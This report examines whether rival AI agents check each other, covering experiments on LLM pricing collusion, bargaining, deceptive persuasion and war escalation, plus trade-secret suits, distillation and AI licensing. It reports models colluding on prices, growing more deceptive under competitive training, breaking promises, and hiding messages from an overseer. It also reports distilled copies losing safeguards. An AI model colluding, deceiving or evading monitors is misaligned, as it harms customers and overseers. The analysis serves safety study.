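Earlier pricing programs that learned by trial and error could also keep prices high, as *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) explains in its summary of work by Fish and colleagues. But those programs often needed long training, and competitors could exploit them. A company can start using a language model to set prices straight away.

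*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) describes experiments in which language models act as competing sellers. It compares their prices with the competitive price, at which neither seller would gain by changing its own price alone. Two copies of the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, set up to be patient, charged 22% more than the competitive price, and two patient copies of a closed-source model charged 57% more. Two short-sighted copies of the closed-source model charged 29% less than the competitive price, which fits the role of patience in the example of the shops.

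Pairing models of different sizes did not restore competition. When a model with 32 billion weights faced one with 14 billion, the larger model proposed in its written reasoning to charge slightly less than the smaller one's $1.80, to win customers without starting a price war. The smaller model followed the larger one's pricing, and prices stayed high.

A plain instruction against collusion was much more effective. It brought the prices of two patient sellers down to 29% below the competitive level. But a company that runs a pricing agent profits from high prices and has little reason to add the instruction unless a regulator requires it. If agents colluded to escape human control, their owners would also lose, so developers would have a much stronger reason to try to prevent it.

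High prices do not prove collusion. In 2011 two simple pricing programs on Amazon raised their prices in response to each other until both listed a biology textbook at $24 million, which presumably benefited neither seller. A regulator looking for collusion needs to know how the agents respond when a rival cuts its price, as well as what they charge.

Two copies of the same model may also cooperate unusually easily. Hammond and colleagues describe an agent that faces a near-copy of itself and might reason that it should cooperate because the other will probably make the same choice. If rival companies rent the same model, their agents could therefore compete less than the companies expect. An army and its opponent are unlikely to use the same model knowingly, but one of them might use a model distilled from the other's.

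Reading agents' messages may not be enough to catch collusion between them. In one experiment, GPT-4 passed a hidden message to another model 26% of the time without alerting an equally capable overseer. The figure for its predecessor, GPT-3.5, was 18%. Success rates rose when the two models shared background knowledge that the overseer lacked. The researchers had asked for the hidden messages, so the experiment shows what the models could do but provides little evidence of how often agents would do it unasked. The agents that attacked Hugging Face did cooperate unasked, but all of them belonged to OpenAI.

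The assumption that agents will stay opposed is reasonable when there are many of them, they are built differently, and their owners benefit from the rivalry. It is weak when a few similar agents can all gain by harming someone none of them represents.

### Are the rivals evenly matched?

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested what happens when agents differ in capability. In December 2025, 69 Anthropic employees let Claude agents buy and sell their belongings for them. Each employee had $100 to spend, and after a short interview the agents made all the decisions. Anthropic ran the market four times with the same people and possessions. In two runs, everyone was represented by Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model at the time, and in the other two, each person had a 50% chance of getting the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 instead. People exchanged goods for only one of the all-Opus runs, in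 which the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

In the mixed runs, people with Opus completed about two more deals than people with Haiku. Across all four runs, Opus got $2.68 more for the same item when selling and paid $2.45 less when buying. These differences are large relative to the median price of $12. In one case, Opus sold a broken folding bicycle for $65, while Haiku sold the same bicycle to the same buyer for $38.

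People with the weaker agent did not seem to notice that it was weaker. On a fairness scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant fair to both sides, Opus's deals averaged 4.05 and Haiku's 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 11 preferred what Haiku got them. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively made no significant difference, so people could not make up for a weak agent by giving it tougher instructions.

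*The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested how AI agents bargain with each other. It used nine models from OpenAI, DeepSeek and Alibaba in every pairing of buyer and seller, including each model with itself. The agents haggled over 50 real products, including cars, electronics and homes, at five budgets. That makes 20,250 negotiations if each combination ran once. No money or goods changed hands.

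The seller's model affected discounts much more than the buyer's did. Discounts differed by only 2.6 percentage points between the best and worst buyers facing a GPT-3.5 seller, but by 14.9 points between the best and worst sellers facing a GPT-3.5 buyer. As sellers, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 made 13.3 times as much total profit as GPT-3.5, and DeepSeek-R1 made 12 times as much. If newer models show the same pattern, a shop would gain more from paying for a better agent than its customers would, and the imbalance between them would grow.

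Some agents also failed the people they represented through their own mistakes. Buyers sometimes spent more than their budget, and sellers sometimes accepted less than the product had cost them. Agents also tended to settle too early when the budget was large. All nine models are now old, and newer ones may make fewer of these mistakes, but a more capable opponent may be better at exploiting those that remain.

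The better-informed agent does not always get the better deal. In *Used Car Salesbots?*, Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026) tested five newer models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Alibaba in 320 bargains each over cheap goods such as rice and soap, with every model playing against a copy of itself. In some bargains, only one side knew the other's limit, which is the most a buyer will pay or the least a seller will accept. Game theory predicts that the informed side will get most of the benefit, but in all five models that side got less than half. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 was a seller that knew the buyer's limit, the buyer still got 70% of the available gain. The informed side tended to make concessions in response to the other side's ambitious opening offer.

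Any comfort this gives people who worry about being outmatched is probably temporary, because the informed agents played badly, and the next experiments show that training can fix that.

The balance-of-power argument depends on how unequal rivals can be and still keep each other in check. A person with Haiku lost a few dollars and could still trade. A hospital whose defensive agent is slightly worse than the attacker's could lose its whole network, since the attacker has to succeed only once. Frontier developers are also currently unequal, with the best Chinese models months behind the best American ones and the best internal models ahead of both. Several unequal rivals may still be safer than a single system that nobody can oppose, which is a good reason to avoid a monopoly, but this doesn't show that the rivals will restrain each other.

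### Who gets hurt when agents compete?

Companies compete for the same customers and politicians for the same voters, and those people can lose whichever side wins. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small open models, Alibaba's Qwen3-8B and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, to win customers, votes or attention. For each task, they trained the models on 1,024 real product descriptions, candidate biographies or news articles and tested them on another 1,024.

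The model wrote two messages about each item, such as two sales pitches for a phone case. GPT-4o-mini simulated twenty people with different personalities, who each commented on both messages and chose one. El and Zou then trained the model to write more like the winner. In a second version, they also trained it to predict the audience's comments, so it could learn why a message had worked. GPT-4o then checked the trained and untrained models' messages for false or harmful content.

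The table shows results for the version that learned from comments. A score of 50% in the third column would mean that training made no difference to the model's success.

| Task | Model | Wins against its untrained self | Misleading messages before training | Misleading messages after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
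| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |

Messages became more misleading in five of the six cases, even though the models had instructions to stay truthful. After training, one model claimed that a watch case was made of silicone, which was not in the product description. Another changed the reported death toll of a bombing from 78 to 80. Both models also became more populist in the election task, which El and Zou count as harmful because populist messages involve scapegoating and oversimplification.

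The paper's headline percentages make the effect sound larger than it is. A 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing means that Llama's share of misleading pitches rose from 2.28% to 2.60%, about three more per thousand pitches. The abstract pairs this with a 6.3% increase in sales, but that figure comes from the other training method, under which deception rose by only 5.7%. The abstract's election figures combine Llama's electoral gains with Qwen's increase in disinformation. The social media figures do come from the same model and training method, and there Qwen's disinformation nearly tripled.

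The results also depend on the audience. El and Zou repeated the experiment with simulated people described by age, sex, education and income instead of by a life story. Misleading sales pitches and populism still increased, but on average election disinformation did not rise, and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell slightly. Real people also preferred the trained Llama's product descriptions, choosing them in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%), but the training used no real customers. El and Zou acknowledge that real people might know enough to punish a false claim, which could make lying less profitable.

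It is also doubtful that competition caused much of this. The two messages in each contest came from the same model, and a monopolist that wanted to sell more phone cases could train its model in the same way. Neither side could answer the other's claims, so the experiment cannot test Brin's argument that rivals will expose each other's lies.

The closest independent check comes from Miceli-Barone and colleagues, who trained Qwen3-8B to make as much money as possible from bargaining, without ever rewarding it for lying. Training it as a buyer moved the price in its favour by 45% of the available gain and lowered its honesty, as judged by GPT-5.2, by 0.35 points on a scale from 0 to 4. Training it as a seller lowered its honesty by up to 0.72 points. In one version, the average price was higher than the untrained buyer's limit, so the buyer would have done better to walk away. This is consistent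 with El and Zou's finding that training for success can make a model less honest, though it also comes from a small model in a simulation.

Miceli-Barone and colleagues also trained a single model to play both sides, so each side faced an equally well-trained opponent, but this did not lead to fair and honest deals. The agents closed fewer deals than before, prices favoured the seller, and in the worst case the two sides together lost 14% of the available gain.

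Agents that lie more do not always win more. *Evolving Deception* (2026) describes bidding contests among models from six developers, including OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek. The models deceived more often when their instructions explicitly allowed it, but they did not win more. One group of strong models won 80% of contests when the instructions did not mention deception and 66% when they allowed it. Customers and rivals may therefore limit how much an agent can gain by lying, although this group still deceived to some extent when its instructions did not mention deception.

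The harm to bystanders could be much worse in a war. Hammond and colleagues cite a simulation in which language models controlled eight countries. All five of the models tested escalated the conflict in some way, even from a neutral start and with peaceful options available. The simulation had no real stakes, and a military would presumably not let a model act alone, so the result is weak evidence about how a real crisis would go. It still counts against the hope that rival military agents will calm each other down. Hammond and colleagues add that AI could also help to prevent wars by mediating, monitoring agreements or finding compromises that people had missed. Those are reasons to build agents that cooperate well, which is nearly the opposite of Domin's plan.

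### Whose aims does an agent serve?

The balance-of-power argument assumes that people know which side each agent is on. But an agent may reflect the aims of its maker, or of its maker's government, while working for someone else.

The best-known official comparison is a September 2025 evaluation of DeepSeek by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department. It found that DeepSeek's models repeated inaccurate and misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives four times as often as the American models tested. One interpretation is that the Chinese government has put its aims into the models. China's 2023 rules give this some support, since they require public AI services to uphold "core socialist values".

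But CAISI belongs to a rival government, and the White House had told it that July to look for party talking points in Chinese models. A test built around the Chinese government's favourite claims is likely to catch Chinese models more often, and one built around Washington's might catch American models more often. The Chinese models may also have picked up some of these claims from Chinese texts without anyone intending it. For a fairer comparison, neutral researchers would write questions about both governments' claims and put them to every model in both languages. Even that would show only what the models say about politics, and an agent that repeats an official line about Taiwan will not necessarily cheat a Taiwanese customer.

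There is a little evidence that political training can affect a model's work. CrowdStrike, an American security company, reported in November 2025 that DeepSeek-R1 wrote seriously insecure code 19% of the time, and 27% when told the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet. CrowdStrike could not establish the cause, but thought it was more likely to be an accidental side effect of training than deliberate sabotage.

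American models can reflect their makers too. In July 2025, users noticed that xAI's Grok 4 sometimes looked up Elon Musk's opinions before answering a controversial question. xAI explained that the model had no opinion and searched for what the company or Musk might have said because it had identified xAI as its maker. xAI changed the model's instructions to stop this. If that explanation is right, nobody had told Grok to follow Musk. Users discovered the behavior only because they could see the model's searches.

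Asking an agent about its intentions does not reliably reveal whom it serves. *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026) tested whether models kept public promises in games with several players. They often broke a promise when they gained by it, and most models' written reasoning showed no sign that they recognised they were breaking one. Models lied about as often in groups of five as in groups of three. Rival agents trying to form an alliance against a dangerous one would have trouble relying on each other's promises.

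Uncertainty about aims can also start needless conflict. Hammond and colleagues explain that an agent that doesn't know what its opponent will accept has to guess, and if it asks for too much, the two may fail to reach an agreement that both would have preferred. Opponents that misjudge each other's strength or goals can end up in a damaging fight for the same reason.

Hidden aims weaken all three premises. Two agents that appear opposed may secretly serve the same company, and one that looks weak may have secret help from another agent. Bystanders cannot avoid a conflict they don't know about. Having one developer's agent check another's work still helps, but a company that suspects nothing has no reason to arrange it.

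## What have rival developers accused each other of taking?

AI developers have accused one another of taking source code, hardware designs and the abilities of whole models. Much of the public record consists of allegations, because a judge has dismissed one of the two largest lawsuits and the other will not reach trial until July 2027. These disputes matter for safety partly because a leading developer whose methods spread quickly has less time for precautions.

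### What a trade secret claim must prove

Under the US Defend Trade Secrets Act, information is a trade secret if it is valuable because others do not know it and cannot easily work it out, and if its owner has taken reasonable steps to protect it. *Understanding AI Distillation In The Trade Secret Context*, a post by the Boston law firm Beck Reed Riden, says that model weights and private training methods easily meet this test. The owner must also show that the defendant acquired, disclosed or used the secret by improper means, such as theft. Buying a product and taking it apart to learn how it works is lawful.

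Unlike a trade secret, a patent can be enforced even against a rival that invents the same method independently. But the inventor has to publish the method, and an AI developer would struggle to tell whether a competitor was using a patented training technique inside its own data centre. Developers therefore keep many methods secret, but the people who know them can leave.

In California, a company can legally hire hundreds of a rival's employees but can't use confidential documents they took, according to Mark Lemley, a Stanford law professor quoted in Reuters' *Apple sues OpenAI, two former employees for trade secrets theft* (2026). Some other states let a company argue that a former employee will inevitably use its secrets in a similar job. California courts reject that argument because it would have much the same effect as a ban on working for competitors, which the state does not allow.

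An engineer's general skill is hard to separate from a former employer's secrets. Someone who has spent two years training models knows which experiments failed, and will probably avoid repeating them at the next company even without copying any files.

### Waymo and Uber

*Apple’s trade secret attack on OpenAI to put onboarding hygiene* (Biermann, 2026) compares Apple's 2026 suit against OpenAI with Waymo's suit against Uber, the best-known fight over the secrets of an autonomous machine. Waymo, which began as Google's self-driving car project, sued in February 2017. It said that Anthony Levandowski, one of its leading engineers, had downloaded about 14,000 confidential files before he left in January 2016 and founded Otto, a self-driving lorry company. Uber bought Otto that August. Waymo became suspicious partly because a supplier accidentally copied it into an email with a drawing of an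 Uber circuit board that resembled its own.

Uber denied using Waymo's secrets. It fired Levandowski in May 2017 after he refused to cooperate with its investigation. In February 2018, a few days into the trial, Uber settled. Waymo got 0.34% of Uber's shares, then worth about $245 million, and a promise that Uber would not use Waymo's confidential information. Because of the settlement, the jury never decided whether Uber had used the files.

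The judge had also referred the matter to prosecutors, who charged Levandowski with 33 counts in 2019. The following year he pleaded guilty to one of them, which concerned a file that tracked the Google project's weekly progress and technical problems. A competitor could have learned from the file how fast Google was moving as well as how its cars worked. A judge sentenced him to 18 months in prison, but President Trump pardoned him in January 2021 before he had served any of it.

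### Is a company responsible for what a recruit took?

Uber had bought the company that Levandowski founded, so it could not easily distance itself from him. xAI had much less evidence connecting OpenAI with xAI's former staff. In August 2025 xAI sued Xuechen Li, an engineer who had worked on Grok and accepted a job at OpenAI. xAI claimed that Li had admitted stealing secrets, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff*. Free Press Journal's *Elon Musk's xAI Trade Secret Lawsuit Against OpenAI Dismissed By US Judge* reports that Li has denied wrongdoing. A month after suing Li, xAI sued OpenAI as well.

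xAI said that eight of its engineers and executives had left for OpenAI in quick succession. It accused Li of uploading its entire source code to a personal cloud account, and a second engineer, Jimmy Fraiture, of copying code to his own device. Several of those who left had talked to the same OpenAI recruiter on Signal, an encrypted messaging app, and had downloaded material while negotiating their job offers.

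Judge Rita Lin dismissed xAI's lawsuit against OpenAI in February 2026, ruling that its allegations were not enough even if true. "Notably absent are allegations about the conduct of OpenAI itself," she wrote, as quoted in Qazinform's *Federal judge dismisses xAI lawsuit against OpenAI over alleged trade secret theft*. xAI had not claimed that OpenAI received the code, used it or made anyone's job depend on handing it over.

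Beck Reed Riden's *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation* explains that xAI had earlier persuaded a court to bar Li from working at OpenAI until he had deleted xAI's confidential information, and that OpenAI then withdrew his job offer. This probably protected xAI's secrets, but it also weakened xAI's position, because Li never had a chance to use the secrets at OpenAI.

xAI tried again with a narrower complaint about a presentation Li gave while OpenAI was recruiting him. It argued that OpenAI was "lagging" in reinforcement learning, which Li understood, and wanted to know how xAI had built Grok 4, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Suffers Second Court Blow In A Month*. Lin dismissed this version in June. She held that xAI had not shown that OpenAI induced Li to reveal secrets, and that a contrary ruling could make employers liable whenever they asked about a candidate's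 past work. OpenAI says it never obtained any of xAI's secrets. Lin did not let xAI amend its complaint again, as Reuters' *OpenAI wins dismissal of trade secret lawsuit by Elon Musk’s xAI* reports, but the company appealed in July, according to MLex's *xAI appealing dismissal of trade-secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). Her rulings did not decide xAI's separate claims against Li.

Lin's reasoning protects engineers, who could hardly get another job if they could not describe their last one. But it also means that a company may learn a lot from interviews without asking for a secret.

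### Apple and OpenAI

In its July 2026 suit, Apple accuses OpenAI's management of the kind of conduct that Lin found missing from xAI's case. The dispute concerns physical products. In 2025, OpenAI bought io Products, a hardware company co-founded by Apple's former design chief Jony Ive, for about $6.5 billion. OpenAI's first major device will reportedly be a screenless speaker that can move by itself and act as a "humanlike AI companion" (Gil, 2026, *Apple Is Coming for the People Building OpenAI's Future*).

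Apple (2026) sued OpenAI, io and two former Apple employees for misappropriating trade secrets and breaking confidentiality agreements. One of the employees, Chang Liu, is an electrical engineer who joined OpenAI in January 2026. Apple says he kept a work laptop, found that a rare bug still let him into Apple's network, and downloaded dozens of confidential files over several weeks while designing hardware for OpenAI. Apple quotes messages in which he allegedly called this access "so funny" and coached a former colleague on copying files without "trouble with the security team".

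The other is Tang Tan, who spent 24 years at Apple and is now OpenAI's chief hardware officer. Apple claims that he told job candidates who still worked at Apple to bring "actual parts" to interviews for "show and tell". It also says that he and his colleagues gave new recruits an internal Apple document about security procedures for departing staff. According to Apple, OpenAI or its partners also misled a supplier into using a secret metal-finishing technique by implying that Apple had agreed.

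Apple says it wrote to OpenAI in February to raise its concerns and never got an answer. OpenAI denies wrongdoing and said in August that Tan had told staff not to use other companies' confidential information.

Apple asked the court in August to order OpenAI to stop using the disputed information and to hand over some evidence early. On 13 October, Judge Edward Davila granted part of the request for early evidence. Infobae's *Un juez ordenó a OpenAI entregarle a Apple sus registros de contratación* (2026) reports that OpenAI had to produce interview guides, scripts and technical presentations connected with the former Apple employees it had interviewed. Davila also allowed Apple to see private messages between Liu and another OpenAI employee, Yu-Ting Peng, and to question both of them and Tan under oath. He refused early access to OpenAI's research on metal finishes, power management and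 batteries, but Apple may submit a narrower request.

Apple worried that evidence might disappear. Its forensic expert claimed that Liu had asked Peng in June to restore certain devices and use them more often, which could overwrite old data. Davila called Apple's concerns about preserving some of the evidence "well-taken" (Schliep, 2026, *Apple Gets Expedited OpenAI Discovery In Trade Secret Case*). The two sides' experts disagree about whether Liu ever used one of the secret files.

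OpenAI made its own accusation the same day, saying that an employee who had come from Apple and returned there after six months had sent more than 100 files about an unreleased device to personal accounts. NDTV's *OpenAI Employee Who Left For Apple Took Files About Unreleased Device* reports that OpenAI also accused the employee of later presenting the product to senior Apple leaders. Apple replied that it had found no OpenAI files on its servers and no sign of such a presentation. It also said that the phone numbers OpenAI listed as receiving the files did not match the number the employee used for work at Apple. Apple said it had asked for more information and that OpenAI went to court instead of answering.

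On 27 November, OpenAI countersued. It repeated this accusation and claimed that Apple was pressuring suppliers not to work with OpenAI. One supplier allegedly moved its OpenAI work to the night shift to avoid overlapping with Apple's, which raised OpenAI's costs. Larson reports in *OpenAI accuses Apple of trade secret theft, unfair hiring restrictions* that OpenAI is also challenging a rule that stops former Apple employees from recruiting their old colleagues for a year, and an agreement that treats nearly everything an employee learns at Apple as confidential.

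OpenAI also offers an innocent explanation for some of the files that former employees still have. It says Apple encourages staff to keep work files in personal iCloud accounts, then makes them leave on the day they announce they are joining a competitor, before anyone can separate the work files from the personal ones. OpenAI calls these "trapdoors", according to CNN. Apple says it gives staff separate work accounts and does not sue people who keep files by accident. Even if OpenAI is right about the accounts, its explanation would not cover any files Liu downloaded after he left.

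Three days later, Apple asked to expand its suit. Mekelburg reports in *Apple alleges OpenAI stole 481 trade secrets, flags hardware chief's role* that Apple now claims that at least 481 secrets were stolen and that Tan moved tens of thousands of confidential files and his whole work email account to a personal computer. The number is a poor measure of any damage, because a single design can contain many secrets and Apple decides how to count them.

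OpenAI has agreed not to use the disputed information while the case continues. Apple describes this as a court order, but Larson reports that OpenAI agreed voluntarily in October, after the judge said he would probably issue an order. The trial is due to begin on 19 July 2027, according to *Apple vs OpenAI* (2026). Neither company has proved its accusations of theft in court.

### How would anyone know that a rival used a secret?

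Even if a jury accepts that a file was stolen, the owner may still have to show that it affected what the rival built. That is harder to show for a model than for a physical product such as a speaker, whose parts and finishes engineers can compare. Someone would have to trace a few lines of stolen code or a training method through a system that its own makers do not fully understand.

Courts have sometimes relied on timing instead. In a 2019 case, the self-driving company WeRide accused its former chief executive and a former hardware manager of taking source code to a new competitor, AllRide. Ten weeks after the manager's last day at WeRide, AllRide demonstrated advanced driving abilities, which WeRide's expert said nobody could have developed independently so quickly. AllRide had also put its radar at the front of the car's roof, as WeRide had, while most competitors put it elsewhere. The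 judge found this evidence persuasive enough to grant an injunction before trial.

Tesla made a similar argument about humanoid robots. In June 2025 it sued Jay Li, a former engineer on its Optimus robot, and Proception, the startup he founded to make robotic hands. Tesla alleged that he copied confidential files to two personal phones and incorporated Proception less than a week after leaving. It also alleged that within five months the startup claimed to have built robotic hands, which Tesla called strikingly similar to its own. Those five months are weaker evidence than AllRide's ten weeks, because a hand is simpler than a self-driving car and an engineer who has spent two years on robotic hands should be able to build another fairly quickly from memory and skill.

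Timing will be an even weaker clue in AI, because every leading developer's models improve quickly. If a model suddenly gets better at mathematics, its developer might have stolen a method, but it could as easily have had the same idea as other laboratories at about the same time.

### Copying a model through its answers

A developer may be able to copy a rival model's skills using only its answers, without access to its weights or anything else inside the rival company. Suppose a startup wants its model to repair faulty programs. It sends 100,000 faulty programs to a stronger model and saves each explanation and repair. It then trains its own model to reproduce these answers, adjusting the weights so that each successive word becomes more likely when the model is given the same program. If this works, the startup's model will also repair programs that were not among the 100,000.

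This is distillation, which developers routinely use to make cheaper versions of their own models. Anthropic describes the technique as "widely used and legitimate". The dispute is over distilling somebody else's model without permission.

In February 2026, OpenAI told the US House Select Committee on China that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions and were using programs to collect its models' outputs for training. Anthropic published more detailed accusations against DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, another Chinese developer. It said they had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, concentrating on its reasoning, coding and ability to act as an agent. In June, Anthropic made a similar accusation against Alibaba in its letter to a Senate committee.

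Anthropic's figures work out at about 670 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer could easily reach, so spreading the work across thousands of accounts makes it hard to spot. The figures come from Anthropic's own records and cover only what people asked Claude, so they don't show how people used the answers. False accounts do not prove distillation either, since Anthropic does not offer Claude in China and even an ordinary user there would have to hide their location. The concentration on a few valuable abilities is better evidence of distillation.

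DeepSeek had answered an earlier version of the charge in 2025, when its paper on the R1 model appeared in *Nature*. It told the journal's reviewers that R1 had not learned to reason by copying OpenAI's examples, but acknowledged that the underlying model had trained on web pages containing AI-generated text. That answer came before OpenAI's statement to Congress and does not address the alleged evasion of access restrictions.

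DeepSeek's low costs are weak evidence that it copied anyone, though people often cite them. R1 reportedly took about $6 million of computing power to train, while GPT-5 reportedly cost more than $2 billion to develop. But the R1 figure covers only the final training, far less than the GPT-5 figure covers.

The US government sided with its own companies in April 2026, when the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy accused China of "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to distil American models. But Musk admitted under cross-examination, in his lawsuit against OpenAI, that xAI, an American company, had "partly" distilled OpenAI's models. He said it was standard practice to use other AIs to validate one's own. Validation, which means checking one model's answers against another's, looks much like distillation from the outside, because both involve sending many organised questions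 and saving the replies.

Courts have not settled whether unauthorised distillation breaks trade secret law. A company that pays to use a model and studies its answers is doing something close to lawful reverse engineering, but it may be breaking a contract, since OpenAI and Anthropic both forbid customers to use outputs to build competing models. The nearest precedent is *Compulife v. Newman* (2020), in which the defendants used a program to collect more than 43 million insurance quotes from a public website in four days. A federal appeals court held that collecting information at this scale could be improper even though anyone could look up a single quote. That court covers three south-eastern states, so its decision does not bind judges in California, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based.

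### Do the safeguards survive copying?

The startup in the example collected only repaired programs. If none of its 100,000 requests involved ransomware, its training data would contain no refusals from the stronger model, and its own model would learn to write code but not when to refuse. A copier could add refusals to the training data, and its model would probably learn to refuse too, but the copier has less reason to pay for those examples because they do not improve the model's scores.

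Other safeguards are separate from the model. Developers run programs that screen requests, and they suspend accounts for suspicious activity. A copy trained on the model's answers does not come with these safeguards, and if the copier publishes the copy's weights, anyone can run it without such checks.

Some evidence suggests that the models accused of copying are less safe. When CAISI used a common technique for getting around refusals in its September 2025 evaluation, DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. This is consistent with distillation weakening safeguards, but does not show that distillation was the cause. DeepSeek may have done less safety training, and CAISI is part of a rival government. A better test would distil one well-protected model into two copies, include refusals in the training data of only one,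 and compare how all three respond to the same harmful requests.

Another experiment suggests that further training can weaken a model's safeguards even when nobody is trying to remove them. According to Beck Reed Riden, researchers at Stony Brook, Carnegie Mellon and Columbia Law School trained models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek on the harmless task of turning plot summaries into prose. Before this training, the models reproduced almost no text from copyrighted books. Afterwards, in response to the same prompts, they could produce as much as 85–90% of the text of a book that was not in the new training material. This shows that a model can lose a restriction and keep the ability it was restricting. The experiment is only indirect evidence about distillation, because it altered existing models and did not create copies.

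The finding is also relevant to trade secrets. If a developer has trained a model on a client's confidential documents, similar training might make the model reproduce some of them, although the researchers tested only books.

### The Navier–Stokes dispute

In autumn 2026, two mathematicians raised the possibility that OpenAI had learned from its customers' unpublished work. OpenAI had announced that an internal model had solved part of a decades-old problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. Tristan Buckmaster, a professor at New York University, objected that OpenAI had access to related work that he and Levent Alpöge had not yet published. Alpöge works for Anthropic but was doing this research in a personal capacity.

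According to Mondaq, the two had worked on these equations and the related Euler equations for many months and had significant results by late August. They relied heavily on OpenAI's Codex and its Astra model, so much of their work had passed through OpenAI's systems. Around early September, OpenAI set its new model to work on the problems, partly to test the model and partly because the company had heard rumours that others were close to a solution. The effort took 88 hours and reportedly cost $22.5 million. About 10,000 agents exchanged some 3 million messages.

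OpenAI says it did not see any of the pair's work until they released it publicly, and that the two sets of results differ. But it says it cannot rule out that data derived from their use of its products, with identifying details removed, helped improve its models. Both statements could be true, because a model can learn from a conversation that no employee has read.

Even if nothing from the conversations reached the model, OpenAI may have benefited from the rumours. Hearing that a famous problem is about to be solved is a good reason to spend $22.5 million on it. Rumours of the first Claude may similarly have led OpenAI to release ChatGPT sooner. Acting on a rumour is not theft, and reaching a result independently does not infringe a trade secret.

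To settle the question, an independent investigator would need to know which customer data was used to train the unreleased model, and when. The model's answers alone would not be enough, because an idea can shape a proof without reappearing in the mathematicians' words. OpenAI's records could largely clear the company by showing that the mathematicians' conversations were never used. If they were used, it would still be hard to say how much they contributed. Alpöge's job may give him an interest in embarrassing OpenAI, but it doesn't affect what the records would show.

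### Do these suits protect the public?

Trade secret law punishes a developer for taking secrets, even if it uses them to build a very safe model. It gives rivals no claim against a developer that trains a dangerous model entirely from its own research. Apple and OpenAI are asking a court to decide who owns some designs, and a verdict for either would not make the resulting speaker any safer.

The public may still benefit if the law helps a careful leader stay ahead. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the highest safety level the leader can keep is its lead divided by enmity. With enmity of 0.5, a lead of 0.4 allows safety of 0.8. If a rival halves that lead through distillation, the maximum falls to 0.4. Distillation also doesn't bring the benefits Gan expects if everyone publishes immediately, because it comes later and usually helps only the company that does it.

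However, a careless leader would get the same protection. The law also encourages all developers to say less, because a company that fails to guard its information loses its claim. Developers that hide their models' reasoning to prevent distillation also make it harder for users to notice behaviour like Grok's searches for Musk's opinions.

Without legal protection, companies might become even more secretive. A developer that can sue over a leak has less to fear from sharing designs with a supplier or letting an outside evaluator examine a model. Lawsuits can also reveal facts that companies would not volunteer. Musk admitted to distillation because a lawyer questioned him under oath in a case about something else.

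Employees are the people most likely to know about unsafe work, but broad confidentiality agreements may frighten them into silence. The Defend Trade Secrets Act protects people who report a suspected violation of the law by revealing a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer. That exemption may not cover an engineer worried about a reckless but legal test, who would then be protected only if another law applied.

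## Which AI systems have been built or released without permission?

Very few AI models have been built or released without a required government licence, because few governments require one. No American federal law makes developers get approval before training or publishing a model, so a model that no official has seen may be legal. Most of the well-documented cases involve other kinds of permission. Someone leaked the weights of Meta's LLaMA in 2023, Microsoft tested an early version of GPT-4 on users in India before the responsible safety board had reviewed it, and smugglers have sent chips to China without the required American export licence.

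### Government approval in China and India

China comes closest to licensing AI. Since August 2023, a company that offers the public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion has had to pass a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. The regulator had registered 346 services by the end of March 2025. In 2024 its office in Nanchuan, a district of Chongqing, ordered a local company to stop giving the public access to ChatGPT through an unregistered service. A national campaign the next year led to action against more than 3,500 AI products, but that figure includes other violations, so it doesn't show how many were unregistered.

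The registration rules exempt systems that a company builds or uses without offering them to the public in China. A Chinese developer can therefore use a powerful model internally for as long as it likes without registering it. Registration gives officials some control over the chatbot output the public sees, but it would do little about an agent that escaped during testing.

Separate rules for humanlike interaction services, such as companion chatbots, took effect on 15 July 2026. Under the regulator's December 2025 draft, a company would have to assess such a service at launch and again when it reached a million registered users or 100,000 monthly users. The company would also have to intervene when users showed signs of emotional dependence, which a single check before launch would probably miss.

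On 1 March 2024, India's IT ministry issued an advisory telling platforms to get the government's explicit permission before offering the public AI models that were unreliable or still being tested. The requirement could have covered every language model, since they all make mistakes. After startups protested, a minister said that it applied only to large platforms. Lawyers doubted that an advisory could bind anyone. On 15 March, the ministry replaced it with a version that asked platforms to label unreliable output instead of seeking permission. India's 2025 guidelines on AI rely mainly on existing laws and voluntary measures.

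### The American review

The United States has a voluntary review for developers' most capable AI models. On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed an order inviting developers to give the government access to these models for up to 30 days before releasing them more widely. Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* reports that an early draft would have made the review compulsory, and that Trump abandoned a May draft with a 90-day window. The signed order rules out compulsory licensing, preclearance or permits. The National Security Agency, an American intelligence agency, uses a classified test to decide which models qualify.

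Officials finished the detailed framework in August and presented it to leading companies at the White House, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. They had not published it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Most of what outsiders know comes from unnamed sources. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities that present a national security risk, but that officials have not clearly defined "state-of-the-art" or "national-security risk". Officials want to receive each model as close to launch as possible, and will keep it in a high-security environment with detailed records of who uses it.

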